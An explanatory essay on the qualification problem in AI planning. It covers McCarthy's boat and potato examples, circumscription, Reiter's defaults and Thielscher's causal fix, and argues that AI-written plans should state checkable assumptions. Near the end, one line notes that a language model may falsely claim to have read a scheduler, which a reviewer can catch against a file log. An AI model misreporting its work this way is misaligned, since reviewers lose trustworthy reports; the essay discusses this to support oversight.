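# The qualification problem and the assumptions an AI plan should declare

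## Why no list of conditions for an action is complete

The qualification problem is that nobody can list or check in advance every circumstance that would stop a real action from working. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named it in the 1970s while trying to write everyday knowledge in a form that a computer program could reason with. The problem affects a person crossing a river as much as a robot stacking boxes, and it also affects anyone who reviews plans that AI systems produce. One safeguard is to make the system list the assumptions behind its plan, but that list will have gaps for the same reason.

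### A planning rule and how it fails

Planning programs use rules that state each action's preconditions and effects. Preconditions are what must be true when someone takes the action for it to have its intended effect, and effects are the facts that hold afterwards. Given these rules and a description of the present situation, a program can search for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, with earlier steps supplying the preconditions of later ones.

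The usual teaching example is a table with toy blocks and a robot arm. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), writes the rule for moving a block as follows:

Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ≡ u ≠ w ∧ v ≠ w ∧ Clear(u, s) ∧ On(u, v, s) ∧ Clear(w, s)

Robot *r* can move block *u* from *v* onto *w* in situation *s* exactly when *u* and *v* are both different from *w*, *u* sits on *v*, and no other block obstructs *u* or *w*. A program can check each of these conditions, but the rule is false for real blocks. Thielscher's robot, Robbie, tries to move block B9 from the table onto block B34. Every precondition holds, yet the move fails. Perhaps the block has stuck to the table, the gripper has jammed, or Robbie has run short of energy. Because the rule contains "exactly when", a program that uses it cannot record the failure without contradicting itself. Adding the condition "the block is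 not stuck to the table" would account for a stuck block but not for a jammed gripper.

Circumstances like the glue and the jam are qualifications. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, define them as conditions that are almost always false but can make an action fail when they hold. Their rarity makes them awkward to plan for. Blocks often have other blocks on top, so a planner would normally check for that, but not for glue.

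### Boats, a dunce and a potato

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) began with the common-sense rule that if things get into a boat at one point on a shore, the boat travels to another point, and the things get out, they will be at the second point. McCarthy called this "too rigid to be true", since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. One can add conditions to rule out those problems, but a critic can then demand that the vertical exhaust stack of a diesel boat must not take a direct hit from a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk. The example is deliberately silly, to show that a condition nobody would think to list can still stop the boat.

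Three years later, McCarthy's *Circumscription* illustrated the problem with a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding further conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of more. The paper also discusses a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines posing it to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the person replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". After bridges are ruled out, the person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row.

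McCarthy calls the man an inventive dunce. When the man hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or lack oars. Once the wording rules out those problems, he suggests that a sea monster may swim up the river and swallow the boat.

The bridge and the helicopter are ways of succeeding that the puzzle left out, while the leak and the monster are ways of failing. Strictly, only the ways of failing are qualifications. But both lists can always be extended, because each repair to the puzzle excludes one particular thing and the dunce can then name another. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to end the argument by adding to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve it without that sentence. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) made the same point about birds. A careful author can exempt penguins and dead birds from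 the rule that birds fly, and someone will then bring up birds with their feet encased in concrete.

The example that stuck in the later literature is starting a car. Ginsberg and Smith point out in *Reasoning About Action II* (1988) that this takes more than turning the key. The car needs fuel, a connected battery and sound wiring, and the tailpipe must not have a potato stuffed in it. They credit the potato to McCarthy. Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (1992), place it in his 1977 paper, but that paper has the hawk and no potato. Thielscher adds that even if the driver checks the tailpipe, it could become clogged while the driver walks round to the front door and sits down.

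### Three difficulties, and what would ease them

Ginsberg and Smith put the matter formally. Write *p(a)* for the preconditions of an action *a*, and *C(a)* for its consequences. The general rule is then:

c ∈ C(a) ∧ holds(p(a), s) → holds(c, do(a, s))

If the preconditions hold in situation *s*, each consequence holds in the situation that results from doing *a*. The rule is true only if *p(a)* contains every condition that matters, and they give three reasons why it will not. The language may lack the words for some condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, or there may be too many to check each time the action comes up. They set the first reason aside and worked on the other two. This division is sensible because the remedies differ.

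More computing power does not let a program state conditions it has no words for. A program whose vocabulary consists of *On* and *Clear* cannot form the sentence "the block is glued down", however long it searches. A richer description of the world helps, and a system that plans in English starts with far more words than any blocks-world program. But Ginsberg and Smith doubt that adding detail ever makes the list of conditions complete. Describing the robot's move in terms of forces and accelerations would make it possible to work out what happens when one block hits another, but the description would be enormously more complex, and similar problems might still arise at the finer level.

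The sheer number of conditions is where better modeling has the most to offer. Put *n* blocks on a table, and each of them has *n* − 1 places it cannot go because another block is there, so the number of prohibitions grows roughly with the square of *n*. Join some blocks with rods, so that moving one drags another, and an exhaustive list can grow exponentially with the complexity of the setting. Ginsberg and Smith replace the whole list with one general constraint, that no two things can be in the same place, and let the program derive the particular cases. The saving is large, but somebody still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. It is inconsistent for an engine to run with a blocked exhaust, but that fact alone leaves open whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato. (A potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle, they remark, would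 surely not prevent takeoff.)

Some conditions also don't follow from any constraint in the program's database. For example, a bookcase may be too heavy for this robot. Ginsberg and Smith believe that few conditions are truly independent of such constraints, because a general fact about heavy objects would cover the bookcase. That is plausible for a room whose contents they chose, but harder to accept for a place that nobody has yet described.

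Someone has to think of a condition before it can be written down, and Kvarnström and Doherty treat this as a problem in its own right. It may be impossible to find all the qualifications with incomplete knowledge of the world, whatever notation is used. A more capable AI system ought to help, since it can draw on more knowledge of how cars, boats and databases fail than most planners have. But it can also propose conditions faster than a reviewer can read them, and the reviewer's time then limits how many can be considered.

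When the relevant facts are already in a program's memory, checking an action's conditions is a matter of computation, and faster machines or better methods help. Ginsberg and Smith show that, in suitably uniform domains, their method can confirm that nothing blocks an action with no more computation than it takes to work out the action's result. When the facts are out in the world, someone or something has to go and look, and a faster processor doesn't help. Tenenberg and Weber observe that drivers turn the key with no guarantee that the car has gas, that the battery is charged or that the fuel pump is intact. Sensors can check some of these conditions, which are ordinary ones, unlike the hawk. But a check only establishes how things stood when it was made, as Thielscher points out with the walk to the car door.

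### Infinitely many, or too many to be practical

Writers on the subject shift between claiming that an action has infinitely many qualifications and claiming that it has too many to list in practice. In a draft of *Circumscription and philosophy* dated 13 September 1979, McCarthy (1979) wrote that stating the conditions for success seemed to require "an infinite amount of detail". McCarthy's 1980 paper has "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications" in the same place. In the 1977 paper, McCarthy gave no quantity and wrote only that we are not willing to delimit in advance the circumstances that might prevent the use of the boat. Tenenberg and Weber refer to a "potentially infinite set", and Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, to "potentially infinitely many" conditions, some of which the reasoner may never have thought about.

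The 1980 wording is the safer claim. Whether there are infinitely many qualifications depends a good deal on how one counts them. A potato in the tailpipe, a turnip and a rag could be three conditions, or they could all fall under "something blocks the exhaust". The count also doesn't settle whether the conditions can be written down, because an infinite set can have a one-line description and a finite list can be too long for anyone to read. The practical problem for writers and reviewers is that whoever writes a list can never show that nothing remains to add, whether the total is infinite or merely very large.

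A list of conditions for using a boat can cover every obstacle with a single entry, "nothing prevents the use of the boat". McCarthy recognized that, taken literally, this means only that a tool can be used for its purpose unless it can't. He still thought it useful because it suggests forming a plan to use the tool. He devised circumscription so that a program could reason with such a condition. Circumscription is a formal rule for assuming that the only obstacles are those the known facts require. However, the entry doesn't give a reviewer any specific condition to check.

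### Complete in the model

A list of conditions can be complete in some settings, such as puzzles, because puzzlers share a convention that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions and what follows from it by common sense. The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented each state of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The problem begins at 331, and eleven crossings bring it to 000. The conditions for a crossing are complete because this notation cannot represent other obstacles, such as a leaking boat. McCarthy comments that if six such people turned up at a real riverbank, one would treat the absence of other obstacles as a hypothesis.

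Ginsberg and Smith openly do the same thing. In their model of a living room, a robot can move an object if nothing is on top of it and its destination is not rounded and is either clear or the floor. They intend this precondition to be complete, meaning that the move succeeds whenever it holds. Later in the paper they mention that the bookcase might be too heavy to move. This is consistent because the precondition is meant to be complete only within their model, which leaves out the bookcase's weight.

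McCarthy (1990) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* that the theory of linear electrical circuits is complete within its model, since it gives the circuit's response to any time-varying voltage. But the theory leaves out other phenomena, such as the current overheating the resistors. In *A Lot of Concepts*, a glossary for logic-based AI, McCarthy calls this a bounded informatic situation, meaning that people decide beforehand which phenomena to take into account. For example, much of celestial mechanics leaves out the gas escaping from a comet, and if the gas turns out to matter, scientists make a new theory. Everyday action, by contrast, often has no prior limit on which facts are relevant.

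The 1990 paper separates "poor" entities, whose details one can often enumerate, from "rich" ones, about which one can always ask a further question. A plan, like a model, is poor. McCarthy's example was his next trip to Japan, which was poor as a plan, with no particular flight or day, but rich as a future event, with details such as what he would eat on the airplane. A list of assumptions can therefore cover everything in a plan and still miss whatever stops the plan from being carried out. Anyone who claims that a list is complete should say what it is complete relative to. A reviewer can test the claim "complete with respect to these configuration files", but not an unqualified claim of completeness.

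### The narrower reading

The qualification problem concerns what might stop an action from working. It is often discussed alongside two related problems about what an action does and doesn't change. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate sentence for every unaffected fact. The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects, such as a television moving when a robot moves the bookcase it sits on.

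Some later logicians have also used the name "qualification problem" for the smaller task of deriving preconditions that nobody wrote down. Vo and Foo point to work by Lin and Reiter in 1994, which starts from the observation that known constraints on the world can imply such preconditions. For example, if no two blocks can occupy the same place, a robot cannot put a block where another already sits, even if the rule for moving blocks omits this.

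Vo and Foo accept this as a special case but argue that McCarthy's problem is much broader. For a gunshot to kill someone, in their example, the gun must be loaded and in working order, the shooter must not miss, the victim must not be wearing a bullet-proof jacket, and no alien may interfere with the bullet. People assume the last condition without considering it, and they must be able to retract the assumption if evidence turns up. Thielscher distinguishes such assumptions more sharply from ordinary preconditions. A precondition that follows from a known constraint is ordinary, and a correct plan must prove that it holds. McCarthy was concerned with conditions that a planner takes to be true without proof. *A Lot of Concepts* gives the example of a passenger on a commercial flight. The need for a ticket is easy to write down, while the need to be wearing clothes should stay unstated unless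 it comes up.

The critics disagree about where Ginsberg and Smith belong. Thielscher counts them among those who narrowed the problem, while Vo and Foo credit them with formalizing the original. Each view has some support, because their paper states the broad problem and then solves much of the narrow one. The critics are right about what McCarthy meant; a hawk over a diesel boat does not follow from anyone's list of constraints. The narrow problem is still worth solving, because a program that derives implicit preconditions will catch real mistakes, and its results can be complete relative to the constraints it started with. But because the two problems share a name, it is easy to mistake a tool for the narrow problem for an answer to the broad one.

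### What this means for a required list

An assumption list contains the conditions that a plan relies on but does not bring about. If a plan includes charging a battery, the charging is a step, and the battery's ability to hold the charge is an assumption. The unlisted remainder is everything else the plan depends on that the list leaves out. McCarthy's argument gives good reason to expect that this remainder is never empty for a plan carried out in the world.

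No planner, human or machine, can therefore comply with a rule that requires it to list "all assumptions." Such a rule encourages planners either to add entries until nobody reads them or to write a single catch-all that nobody can check. An organization that wants assumption lists from its AI systems needs to decide what purpose an incomplete list should serve before it drafts the rule.

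## Stating a default for everything not listed

McCarthy proposed replacing the growing list of exceptions with a single rule, that people can cross a river by boat unless something prevents it. He also proposed a formal way to assume that nothing prevents the crossing unless the known facts require otherwise. The rule names no obstacles, so nobody has to amend it when they think of a new one. Obstacles such as missing oars, leaks and sea monsters go into separate sentences, and a program can start with two or three of these and add more later.

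A supposition like this is a default, a conclusion one accepts unless information counts against it. A plan that lists five assumptions also relies on a default, stated or not, about everything else. How much a reviewer can learn from that default depends on what information could have overturned it, and the logic shows where that information enters.

### Why ordinary logic cannot express a default

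In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion. Write A ⊢ q for "q follows from the facts in A", and A ⊂ B for "B contains all the facts in A". Then:

If A ⊢ q and A ⊂ B, then B ⊢ q.

A proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier sentences. If the premises in A are enough for the proof, they are all still present in B, so the same proof works there. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Defaults lack it:

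From "there is a boat", we can conclude that people can cross in it, unless we also know that the boat leaks.

The second line includes every fact in the first, but the conclusion no longer follows. McCarthy points out that adding axioms or ordinary inference rules cannot produce this behavior, because the argument about proofs would apply to the enlarged system too. A default needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which adding a fact can mean that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

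Databases often rely on the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats a statement as false if the database gives no support for it. In an example from *Defaults* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), a program that knows only *p* concludes that *q* is false, and stops concluding this once someone adds *q*. Travelers reason the same way when they conclude that a train doesn't run because the timetable doesn't list it.

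### Circumscription

Circumscription works for any property, not only that of being an obstacle. One supposes that the only things with the property are those the known facts require to have it. Let P be the property and A(P) the known facts that involve it. Write A(Φ) for the same facts with some other property, Φ, in place of P throughout. To circumscribe P is to accept the following for any Φ one cares to try:

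[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x.(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x.(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". Φ is a rival proposal about which things have the property. The left side requires Φ to fit all the known facts and to include only things that P also includes. If both conditions hold, then P includes nothing that Φ leaves out. So no smaller rival fits the facts, and P covers only what it has to cover.

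In McCarthy's simplest example, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. If Φ is the property of being A, B or C, it fits these facts, so the formula implies that there are no other blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, this Φ no longer fits, and the conclusion no longer follows. If the only fact is that A is a block or B is a block, circumscription implies that one of them is the only block, but not which one.

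Circumscription can also be described in terms of possible situations. Among the situations that fit the facts, call one minimal if P could not lose a member without violating a fact. McCarthy proved that whatever circumscription yields is true in every minimal situation, but sometimes there are none. *More on Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (McCarthy, 1980) gives an example in which the facts require that beyond every number there is a larger one with property P. A number can always be removed from P without violating that requirement, so there is no smallest P, and circumscribing it leads to a contradiction.

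### Moving a block

McCarthy applied the rule to the familiar table of blocks. The central axiom is:

If ∀z. ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s), then on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)).

In words, if nothing (no *z*) prevents the move of *x* onto *y* in situation *s*, then *x* is on *y* afterwards. The symbol ¬ means "not". Three more sentences, in which ∨ means "or", name things that do prevent a move:

¬isblock(x) ∨ ¬isblock(y) → prevents(NONBLOCK, move(x, y), s)
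¬clear(x, s) ∨ ¬clear(y, s) → prevents(COVERED, move(x, y), s)
tooheavy(x) → prevents(weight(x), move(x, y), s)

Suppose a program wants to move block A onto block C in the present situation, *s0*. It needs to show that nothing prevents this, so it circumscribes the property of preventing this particular move, using the three sentences as its facts. It then tries the smallest possible rival, a Φ that is true of nothing at all. With that Φ, the sentence about covered blocks becomes "if A or C is covered, then something false is true", which can hold only if neither is covered. The other two sentences work the same way, and the result is:

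isblock(A) ∧ isblock(C) ∧ clear(A, s0) ∧ clear(C, s0) ∧ ¬tooheavy(A) → ∀z. ¬prevents(z, move(A, C), s0)

(The published formula has B in the two places where C belongs. This must be a slip, because A is sitting on B and B is therefore not clear.)

The program still has to establish the five conditions on the left. It has explicit statements that A and C are blocks. The only "on" fact it has is on(A, B, s0), so circumscribing "on" lets it conclude that nothing else is on anything, and therefore that A and C are both clear. It may also have a statement that A is light enough. If not, it can circumscribe again, assuming that if A were too heavy, the facts would imply it. From these five conditions, the program concludes that nothing prevents the move, and the central axiom then implies that A will be on C.

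If we add the fact on(D, C, s0), circumscribing "on" leaves two pairs of blocks instead of one. C is no longer clear, so COVERED prevents the move. The empty Φ no longer fits, and the program can no longer conclude that A will end up on C. It also can't conclude that the move will fail, because the central axiom covers only the case in which nothing prevents the move.

A new kind of obstacle requires one new sentence, such as glued(x) → prevents(GLUE, move(x, y), s), and the central axiom does not change. This improves on the rule that Thielscher's robot Robbie used, where a failed move contradicted the rule itself. If A fails to arrive on C although all five conditions hold, a program using McCarthy's axiom can infer from that observation that something prevented the move, even if it has no sentence about the cause.

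The drawback is that the program has to treat obstacles as objects, just as it treats blocks. McCarthy expected philosophers to resist this, but he pointed out that people ordinarily talk this way. They say there is "something wrong with the boat" and ask whether a lack of oars is all that is wrong with it. He challenged doubters to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without referring to such objects.

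His notes from August 1980 nevertheless give a neater version without them. An action has its normal consequence if it is *doable*, and one sentence for each obstacle gives a case in which it is not. From a sentence about heavy blocks and another about covered destinations, circumscribing "not doable" yields:

doable(move(x, y), s) ≡ ¬tooheavy(x, s) ∧ clear(y, s)

This has the same "exactly when" form as the textbook planning rule that failed for real blocks. McCarthy thinks the forms match because researchers who write such rules have in effect already circumscribed, "naively", from a list of obstacles that people recognize is incomplete. A list of preconditions that looks complete therefore contains an unstated default. So does an AI system's plan that gives five conditions and stops, because a reader will tend to assume there are no others.

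### Abnormal, disabled and Reiter's defaults

McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, moved from "prevents" to a more general predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". A rule holds for whatever is not abnormal, and the program circumscribes *ab*. Since every object is abnormal in some way, the predicate applies to one aspect of an object at a time. McCarthy's 1985 draft of the paper has these rules about birds:

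bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)
ostrich(x) → ab(aspect2(x))

The ostrich rule only stops the program from using the bird rule. Under a further rule, ostriches don't fly unless they are abnormal in a third aspect, which allows for an ostrich that does. Having feathers depends on a separate aspect, so an ostrich still has feathers by default. The draft treats moving blocks the same way. A moved block arrives at its destination unless the move is abnormal in a certain aspect. The move is abnormal in that aspect if the block is covered or too heavy, or if the destination is occupied.

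Someone also has to decide which predicates the program may adjust to keep abnormality low. In the bird example, the program adjusts which things fly and takes as given which things are birds. If it may also adjust which things are birds, ostriches, penguins and canaries, it can eliminate all abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. Even with a sensible choice of predicates, a program can avoid the abnormality its author had in mind by assuming a different one.

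Ginsberg and Smith describe a version that several authors had suggested for actions in particular, using a predicate *disabled*:

If holds(p(a), s) and ¬disabled(a, s), then holds(c, do(a, s)).
If holds(q(a), s), then disabled(a, s).

The program checks the preconditions *p(a)*. It assumes that *disabled* is false unless it has already derived from some qualification *q(a)* that the action is disabled. If the preconditions hold and *disabled* is assumed false, the consequence *c* follows. This separates the conditions that someone has to establish from those that everyone assumes, which is equally useful in a written plan.

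Their objection is to the second line, which has to name the disabling conditions. Suppose it says that a block at the destination disables a move. This is wrong if a rod joins block A to block B, because moving A to B's place also moves B out of the way. The rule therefore needs an exception for joined blocks, but that exception fails if a third block is where B would have to go. A default keeps the main rule short, but the statements about obstacles still need qualifications and are no more reliable than before.

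Ginsberg and Smith write their assumption about *disabled* in the notation of default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, in the same journal issue as McCarthy's *Circumscription*. A simple default rule has the form:

α : β / γ

A default rule has the form "if α holds, and β is consistent with everything known, conclude γ". The lecture notes *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* call α the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the consequent, and allow several justifications in one rule. The rule for *disabled* has no prerequisite and amounts to "if it is consistent to suppose that the action is not disabled, suppose so". Antoniou gives the presumption of innocence as another example. If someone is accused, and innocence is consistent with the evidence, conclude that the person is innocent. A court can apply this rule even when innocence is not the more probable conclusion,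 because it fears convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one.

McCarthy wrote that default logic and circumscription give the same results in simple cases, but they differ in the blocks example. Suppose the default is that one block is not on another unless a fact states it. A program using Reiter's default logic can then conclude, for each block named in its facts, that the block isn't on A, but it needs a separate default to conclude that there are no blocks on A. Circumscription yields the general statement directly. Written plans contain both kinds of statement, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other. For example, "none of the twelve faults in the manual is present" is a weaker assurance than "there is no fault", because the manual may not list every fault.

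The two also pose different computational problems. A program using default logic must establish that a supposition is consistent with everything else, so it has to reason about all its facts together. Circumscription stays within logic, but somebody has to find the right Φ. In 1985, McCarthy reported that no problem-solving programs used circumscription. The draft includes a 21-step proof that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches, which McCarthy worked through with an interactive theorem prover. The prover could not carry out the circumscription, so he had to enter the result as an assumption.

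### Elaboration tolerance

A default is useful only if new information can override it. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defined elaboration tolerance as the ability to accept changes to a description without starting over. He wrote that the ability to accept an added precondition is a criterion for a good solution to the qualification problem. His earlier note, *A research problem in elaboration tolerance, facts about visas* (1988), gives an everyday example. People learn about travel before they learn about visas, so it must be possible to add visa rules to knowledge that made no provision for bureaucratic requirements.

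The 2003 paper tests the idea with variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The original list had 19, and McCarthy added another that year. In one of them there is an oar on each bank. One person can cross with a single oar, but two people need both. McCarthy's crossing rule already has an exception for abnormal crossings, so one more sentence is enough:

If Card(group) > Card({x | Oar(x) and Holds(In(x, Boat), s)}), then Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s)).

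*Card* is the number of members in a set. If a group has more members than the boat has oars, its crossing from bank *b1* to bank *b2* is abnormal, and the ordinary crossing rule does not apply. The solution is to send a cannibal to get the other oar and then solve the original puzzle. Amarel's three-digit notation cannot represent oars, so anyone who wanted to add them would have to redesign it.

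Another variant adds a bridge. This too needs only additional sentences, and the boat can stay in the description unused. But if a variant has four missionaries and four cannibals, adding a sentence that says so contradicts the statement that there are three of each. Someone has to change the numbers in the description, which McCarthy calls "minor brain surgery". People find all three changes equally easy, since each takes one sentence in English.

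McCarthy admitted that he didn't know how to write a logical description that would tolerate most of the variants. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, addressed all 19 variants in a single logic of action and change. They divided the description into objects, as programmers do with software. Other parts of the description cannot depend on an object's inner details, so changing one object does not affect the rest.

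When an AI system writes a plan in English, a reviewer can add a condition such as "the building has no power on Saturday" as easily as one can add a bridge to the puzzle. Working out what follows from the condition is much harder. For the variant in which the boat holds three people, McCarthy wrote that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can. A reviewer who adds a condition should therefore have the planner work through the steps again, rather than assume that adding the sentence has updated the plan.

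### From puzzles to riverbanks

McCarthy suggested that circumscription serves as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention nothing relevant is missing, but only as "a rule of conjecture" in real life. At a real river, the conclusion that the boat is usable is correct only if the reasoner considered all the relevant facts, and circumscription cannot check whether it did. In the block-moving example, McCarthy says explicitly that the truth of the circumscribed formula depends on how good the program was at finding the relevant statements.

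A conclusion reached by default doesn't show the reader which facts it was based on. Imagine two programs that both plan to move block A. One has read the weight of every block on the table, and the other has no information about weight. Both can conclude, in the same words, that nothing prevents the move. The conclusion can also depend on vocabulary. McCarthy noted that circumscription gives different results depending on whether one describes the blocks by which is *on* which or by which is *above* which, and compared the choice to that of a coordinate system in physics.

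None of this makes the default a mistake. People set out in boats without considering sea monsters, let alone estimating the probability of one, and McCarthy thought that intelligent programs must jump to conclusions in the same way. He wrote that a program that has made a plan on this basis might carry it out at once, or might more cautiously look for additional facts that would require a change. The cautious course suits plans whose failure would have serious consequences. A reviewer can tell which course a planner took only if the planner reports where it looked.

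Failing to find an obstacle is better evidence that none exists if the search would have found one. McCarthy's 1980 notes discuss a related form of reasoning, "If that were true, I would know it", with an example from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson: if Henry Kissinger were nine feet tall, I would know it. Circumscription also supports the conclusion that Kissinger's height is ordinary, as long as no known fact suggests otherwise. But the belief that one would know if he were unusually tall gives more confidence that one hasn't missed such a fact. Similarly, it is reasonable to suppose that block A is light enough if the program's facts include the weights of heavy blocks, but much less so if nobody recorded any weights.

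Convention can also determine what silence means. In McCarthy's example, a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top. The customer can refuse to pay, even if he never said that his bird could fly. If the builder includes a top and the customer complains about the expense because his bird is a penguin, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said that the bird couldn't fly. This convention works even if most of the birds in question can't fly, since its purpose is to settle who has to speak up. A planner's silence about a condition can mean either "I suppose this is fine" or "you would have told me otherwise". The second reading is safe only if the people who would know about a problem also know that the planner is relying on them to report it.

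### Wording the clause

McCarthy's expression prevents(z, move(A, C), s0) includes both an action and a situation, and circumscription always works from a particular set of facts. A default clause in a plan should therefore name the step it covers, how long it holds, and what the planner looked at. Given the point about Kissinger, it should also state what that search would have revealed.

Suppose an AI system plans to move a company's customer database to a new server on Saturday night. A weak clause would be:

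> This plan assumes that no unforeseen issues prevent the migration.

Like the catch-all entry about the boat, this gives a reviewer nothing to check. An informative clause would be:

> The planner knows of nothing that would prevent step 4, the switch to the new server at 1 a.m. on Sunday. At 4 p.m. on Friday it read the job scheduler and the application's configuration files, and found nothing else that writes to the old database. These sources would show any automatic job but not a script that someone runs by hand, and the planner did not ask the staff about such scripts.

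A reviewer can open the scheduler and see whether the planner read it correctly. A colleague in finance who runs a script by hand at the end of each month can see that the plan overlooked that script. Anyone who schedules a new job on Friday evening can tell that the clause is out of date. The clause still leaves many things unmentioned, from a fire in the server room to a fault in the new disks, but it no longer implies that the planner checked them.

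The extra length is manageable because steps that depend on the same search can share one description of it. It also helps if the system logs the files it opens. A language model can write "the planner read the job scheduler" even when it did not, and the reviewer can check that claim against the log.

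## Checking whether the plan breaks its own defaults

A default clause records what the planner knew when it checked the situation, but the plan's own steps then change that situation. Suppose step 2 shuts down a server and step 5 copies files from it. A reviewer who checks step 5 against the present situation finds the server running and sees no problem. Such plans also caused problems for the logic of defaults. When one action made a later one impossible, the rule of assuming that as little as possible goes wrong also allowed an absurd outcome, in which the earlier action fails for no reason and the later one succeeds.

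### Gluing a block and then moving it

Thielscher demonstrates the defect with the robot Robbie, which has some glue and two clear blocks, A and B. Block A is on the table. Robbie can glue A to the table in situation *s* exactly when:

Has(Robbie, Glue, s) ∧ Clear(A, s) ∧ On(A, Table, s) ∧ ¬Ab(Movable(A), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(Robbie)), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Usable(Glue), s)

The conditions about having glue and about A's position are ordinary preconditions. The *Ab* conditions are defaults, that nothing abnormal stops A from being movable, the gripper from functioning or the glue from being usable. Moving A onto B relies on the same defaults about A and the gripper. One more sentence describes what glue does:

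GluedToTable(x, s) → Ab(Movable(x), s)

Nothing in the description suggests trouble at the start. Robbie should therefore be able to move A onto B, and should also be able to glue A to the table. After gluing A, Robbie should be unable to move it. Yet circumscription, which keeps abnormalities to a minimum, supports none of these three conclusions, because the axioms allow both of the following:

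| | Intended | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| The only abnormality | A is immovable after the gluing | A is immovable at the start |
| Gluing A at the start | succeeds | fails |
| Moving A at the start | succeeds | fails |
| Moving A after trying to glue it | fails | succeeds |

Some abnormality is unavoidable, because if nothing is wrong at the start, the gluing works, and a glued block counts as abnormal. Each column has only one abnormality, and neither column's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both columns are minimal.

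Logicians call the right-hand column an anomalous model, where a model is one complete way things could be that fits the axioms. In other anomalous models, the fault lies with the gripper or the glue. A conclusion has to hold in every minimal model, and every action is impossible in at least one of them, so Robbie cannot conclude that any action is possible. This is true even if Robbie doesn't intend to use the glue, because the axioms also cover what would happen if it did.

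Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, gives a version with a car. Someone tries to put a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. In the anomalous model, the potato is too heavy to lift, so the engine starts.

The logician Vladimir Lifschitz discovered the defect. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (1987), he avoided it by describing the causal connections between actions and changes and applying circumscription to that description. The causal statements don't refer to particular situations, so supposing that one attempt at gluing fails doesn't shorten the list of causes. But Kvarnström and Doherty point out that Lifschitz's method doesn't provide for side effects.

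### Assuming away only what has no cause

Only one of the abnormalities in the two columns has a cause. Gluing explains why A is immovable afterwards, but nothing explains why A would be immovable at the start. Thielscher fixes this by applying the default only to abnormalities that have no cause. Robbie assumes that nothing is abnormal to begin with and that no outside influence makes anything abnormal later. If Robbie's own action causes an abnormality, the program treats it as an ordinary effect of that action.

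Robbie now reasons forward. By default, A is movable, the gripper works and the glue is usable, so the gluing succeeds. A causal rule then makes A immovable, so the later move fails. Robbie has not had to give up any default, and has no reason to suppose that the gluing fails. Thielscher proves that all three intended conclusions follow.

If "glued blocks are immovable" is written as a plain implication, it also lets a reasoner infer that if A is movable, it is not glued. The anomalous model depends on this reverse inference. A causal rule allows only the inference from gluing to immovability.

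An abnormality caused by an action lasts until something removes it. If Robbie glues A, moves other blocks for a while and then returns, A is still stuck. Even a possible effect can rule out a default assumption. If exposing the glue to air might dry it out, Robbie can assume that the glue is usable now, but can't conclude whether it will be usable afterwards.

In the 1980s, Yoav Shoham proposed the simpler idea of ruling out abnormalities at earlier times first. This gives the right answer about the glue, because the unexplained failure would come before the explained one. But it does badly with uncertain events. The 1996 paper describes a neighborhood where a "tail pipe marauder" sometimes stuffs potatoes into the tailpipes of parked cars. Under Shoham's rule, a driver who parked there would always conclude that the marauder had stayed away.

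Thielscher's repair also has drawbacks. Someone has to supply the causal rules, and a standard reasoning program must consider and exclude every known abnormality before it can assume that none is present. Thielscher leaves this computational problem open.

### When to retry a failed step

The best response to a failure depends on its kind. Thielscher calls a qualification strong if it makes the action physically impossible, as when A is glued down. Retrying is then pointless until something removes the cause.

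A weak qualification lets the action go ahead but without its usual effect. For example, Robbie lifts a slippery block, A, off B, intending to put it on C, and the block slides out of the gripper onto the table. A second attempt has to start from the table, so repeating the original instruction, "move A from B to C", would no longer make sense. In a software plan, a request to pay an invoice may time out after the payment has gone through, and a planner that repeats the request will pay twice.

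An accident is a failure that does not normally recur. For example, Robbie might drop a block that isn't slippery. Thielscher's policy is to assume that the first drop was an accident and try again, but to conclude after a second drop that the block cannot be carried. To see why this is sensible, suppose that Robbie accidentally drops 1 block in 100, and that 1 block in 1,000 is so slippery that Robbie always drops it. After one drop, an accident is about ten times as likely as a slippery block. Two accidents in a row have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so after two drops a slippery block is about ten times as likely as two accidents.

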